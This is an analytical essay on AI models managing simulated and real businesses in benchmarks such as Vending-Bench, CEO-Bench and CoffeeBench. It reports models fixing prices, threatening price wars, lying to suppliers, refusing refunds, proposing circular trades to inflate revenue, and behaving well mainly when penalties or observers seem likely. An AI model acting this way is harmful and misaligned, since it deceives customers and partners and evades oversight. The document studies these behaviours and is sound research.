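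The game also favours breaking truces, because each model's goal in the July prompt was to make more money than the others. Suppose a truce earns two rivals an extra $10 a day each, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. If one breaks the truce and gains $20 while the other loses $10, the one that broke it moves $30 ahead. Even a very patient contestant might therefore break a truce, although with three players a truce can still help two of them pull ahead of the third.

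An entry titled *Andon Labs*, in an online digest of Anthropic's report on the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an Arena prompt that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown after a year. Such a threat would give even a model that cared about its own distant future a reason to put this year's ranking ahead of its rivals' trust. The July prompt may have been different.

### Misconduct that requires patience

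Some of the bad behaviour in these simulations requires long-term thinking. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.8 agreed to fix prices and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price, and pointed out that it had the reserves to outlast them. Patient sellers can use this sort of threat to keep prices high.

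Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's supplies. If the plan had worked, it would have produced lasting income that the rival could not easily take away. A patient manager has more reason than an impatient one to try this.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that, in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but this explains only part of the difference, since a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

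Later models from the same developer sometimes behaved better and sometimes worse. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game in July. By September, Opus 5.5 had considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never taken part, although it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

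These changes took only a few months, so a company's customers may have little reason to expect a new model to behave like the old one, even if both come from the same developer.

### Honesty that depends on penalties

Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than the Claude models just before it, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It showed none of their other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, which had included lying about having paid refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Opus 4.6 avoided refunds and coordinated prices while making a record profit.

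However, Opus 4.8's better conduct seemed to depend on the risk of punishment. It declined one proposal to raise prices together, reasoning that collusion was risky and probably against the rules. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

Sales records don't show whether a model refused to misbehave on principle or because it feared penalties. But as in the repeated games, a model that fears penalties may stop behaving well when nobody is watching or the business is about to close, while one that refuses on principle may keep behaving well.

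Misconduct carried little risk for such a model in the Arena. The models could report misconduct to management, but no report led to action. Each received the same automatic reply, that action might or might not follow. TechRepublic compares this with a company whose complaints procedure never changes anything.

Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, but it was willing to lie in negotiations and fix prices. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect the misconduct rather than how much harm it would do. If so, such a model would be most dangerous to customers in trades like cloth dyeing, where poor quality takes months to appear.

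### Customers who leave

CEO-Bench is a better test of whether a model looks after customers, because neglecting them reduces later sales. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. The table shows the best run for each of the three models that finished with more than the starting $1 million. It also includes a simple program that follows fixed rules.

| Manager | Customers in the best run | Final cash in the best run | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
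|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | A smaller base, kept into the final week | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fast early growth, none left by day 420 | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | A large early base, none left from mid-simulation | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Rule-based program | Concentrates on a few groups | $15.8 million | Not reported |

GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers for the last 80 days of the simulation. This would be a disaster for a real company, but it may have been sensible in the simulation, because advertising and product development cost money immediately and bring in revenue later. A manager who knows the end date should stop paying for them once there is too little time to earn the money back.

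Fable 5's best run suggests that keeping customers until the end was worth little. A forecasting script the model wrote on day 469 starts with $12.59 million in cash and about 7,000 customers. The company finished with $12.63 million, so the last month added only about $43,000, a third of one percent of the final balance. GPT-5.6 Sol had different customers, who might have been worth more. Still, its decision to let them go is not good evidence of impatience, because their loyalty after day 500 did not count toward the score.

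Opus 4.8 lost its customers much earlier, with about half the simulation left. After growing early on, it turned to harvesting, which means taking profit from existing customers while spending less to keep them. An impatient manager would do the same, but Opus 4.8's own analysis on day 231 suggests that the strategy was already failing. Of the roughly 16,000 customers whose subscriptions were up for renewal that week, about 85% had cancelled.

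Those cancellations alone don't show whether the model was impatient. Customers may have left because it had already cut quality to raise its cash balance, which would mean it sacrificed the future too early. Or competitors may have raised customers' expectations faster than the model could improve the product. In that case it faced a high risk of the business ending, and a patient manager might have done the same.

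Poor planning explains much of the failure in CEO-Bench. Claude Opus 4.7 cut spending early and tried to protect its cash, as a firm with a very high hurdle rate might. Its best run ended with about $71,000, or 7% of its starting balance. Since only the final balance counted, any manager, however patient or impatient, would have wanted a different strategy.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days. A model whose only fault was ignoring the distant future should have done relatively well, but every model they tested finished below its starting balance. Fifty days may be too short to recover the cost of attracting customers, so this test is inconclusive. The rule-based program is stronger evidence that final cash does not measure patience. It keeps prices fixed and makes no forecasts, yet it earned more than every model. Its designers had tuned it by trying many versions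 in the simulation, an advantage the models did not have.

Better forecasting was associated with better results. Each week, the models predicted their cash four weeks ahead. Early in the simulation, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three weaker models. This fits the theory that poor forecasters can behave as if they were impatient, but the comparison covers only five models, and Opus 4.8 lost its customers despite its accurate forecasts.

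A manager can also benefit its own company while harming others. *CEO Arena* (2026) has eight AI-run companies compete for 500 days with delayed feedback. It estimates a model's effect on its rivals by rerunning the same market with a standard policy in that model's place. Most models had negative average returns, and some models' gains came with losses for the market as a whole. A patient manager avoids causing such losses only if they eventually reduce its own company's profit.

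### Revenue targets

Pressure to meet a target can lead a model to misconduct that it avoids elsewhere. In one version of CoffeeBench, Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters the same revenue target. GPT-6 Astra responded by proposing circular trades, in which the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices. Both can then report more revenue without selling any more coffee to customers.

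Astra never lied in the vending tests, so its conduct there did not predict what it would do with a revenue target. The target resembles the quarterly earnings forecasts that lead human executives to delay projects and cut research. Unlike these delays and cuts, circular trading makes the accounts misleading, but both responses raise a figure for the current period without making the business more valuable.

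A fraud of this kind needs a willing partner. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every proposal, while other rivals often accepted. Its refusals did not come from a lack of business ability, since it earned the most in the main test, which had no revenue target (about $15,900, compared with Astra's $14,400). If every firm in an industry used a model that accepts these trades, no firm would refuse them, and collective fraud could become easier even if each copy of the model had passed a test in which it worked alone.

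The simulation limits the profit from circular trades by valuing goods at the end without using prices from firms that trade in both directions. This resembles paying a manager partly according to the value of the business, as judged by a valuer who can recognize one sort of fraud. The valuation method does not stop a model from reporting higher revenue if revenue is its target. The simulation also cannot show whether the model would give up the fraud to avoid an investigation the following year, because it ends before then.

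### Errors that look like impatience

An impatient manager gives up later profit to get more now, while a forgetful or overly generous one may lose profit both now and later. In the vending tests, Opus 4.8 made two mistakes that brought it no quick gain. It often left its machine mostly empty, as an owner might before closing a shop. It also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. Opus 4.8's total included more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced membership.

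Opus 4.8 did much worse at its highest reasoning setting than at a lower one, and Andon Labs suspects a problem with memory. At the highest setting, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it had to replace its history with a summary more than twice as often to stay within its context window. Writing more should not change how much weight the model gives to next month's profit, so forgetting is a more likely explanation than impatience.

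CEO-Bench clears each model's record of its actions at the start of every simulated week, leaving only its instructions and a notes file that it can edit. A model that didn't write down a promise to a customer could therefore break it without comparing what it would gain and lose. To measure patience, researchers need to check that the model still had a record of the promise.

An early shop with real customers had similar problems. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It sold some goods at a loss and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Selling at a loss can bring in future business, but directing payments to a nonexistent account brings in nothing now or later. A model this unreliable would protect a firm's reputation poorly even if it gave great weight to later profits.

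### Shops with real customers

A real shop avoids two weaknesses of the simulations. Its customers can stop coming if it treats them badly, and it does not have to close on a date fixed in advance. Andon Labs has moved from office kiosks to larger businesses, and its website lists a market and a café among its real-world projects.

The public record of these businesses contains little evidence about patience so far. Distill Intelligence, a website that collects company news, reports that an Andon Labs agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, closed business deals and hosted events for AI agents. Mona lost money on one event to gain what the site calls strategic exposure.

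A patient manager might accept a loss in return for publicity, but people also often cite publicity to explain an event that simply went badly. To tell which happened here, we would need to know what Mona expected before the event and whether it brought in customers afterwards. Even then, a single event could not establish a discount rate, and 44,000 kronor (roughly $4,500) is a small amount for a business with rent and wages to pay.

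Even several years of sales figures would not show on their own how patient an AI manager is, because a shop can lose money by investing in its reputation or by buying the wrong stock. Decisions that weigh present profit against future business would reveal more, such as whether to replace a faulty product when the customer has no legal right to a replacement. If the owners step in whenever the AI manager treats a customer badly, the shop's reputation reflects their patience as well as the model's.

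### Goals in the prompt and suspected simulations

In most of these tests, the researchers chose the time horizon. A model that maximizes its bank balance on day 365 is following its prompt, and it might manage the same machine differently if the owner asked for a business that would last twenty years. The results mainly show what happens when owners give a capable model a short-term target. They are consistent with the concern about owners who set a one-year goal because customers' trust is hard to measure.

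The software around a model also affects its behaviour. Chen and colleagues reran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with their developers' own programming tools instead of the simple set-up from the main tests. Both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that instructions written for software engineering caused the change. A company that ran the same model in a different tool might therefore get a less careful manager.

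Many models also suspect that they are in a simulation. A model may treat people worse if it thinks they do not exist, or behave better if it thinks researchers are watching. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated, and Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what punishments the designers might have programmed. Opus 4.8 accepted one price-fixing deal on the grounds that the simulation allowed it, and refused another because it might break the rules.

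Researchers could test whether an AI is impatient or just following the scoring rules by changing one rule at a time. They could let Vending-Bench customers who were refused a refund stop buying, and then compare games that end on a known date with games that might end on any day. If Opus 5 began paying refunds once customers could leave, its July conduct would have been a response to the missing penalty. If it still refused with most of the year ahead, and its notes showed that it knew what the lost customers were worth, impatience would be a much more likely explanation.
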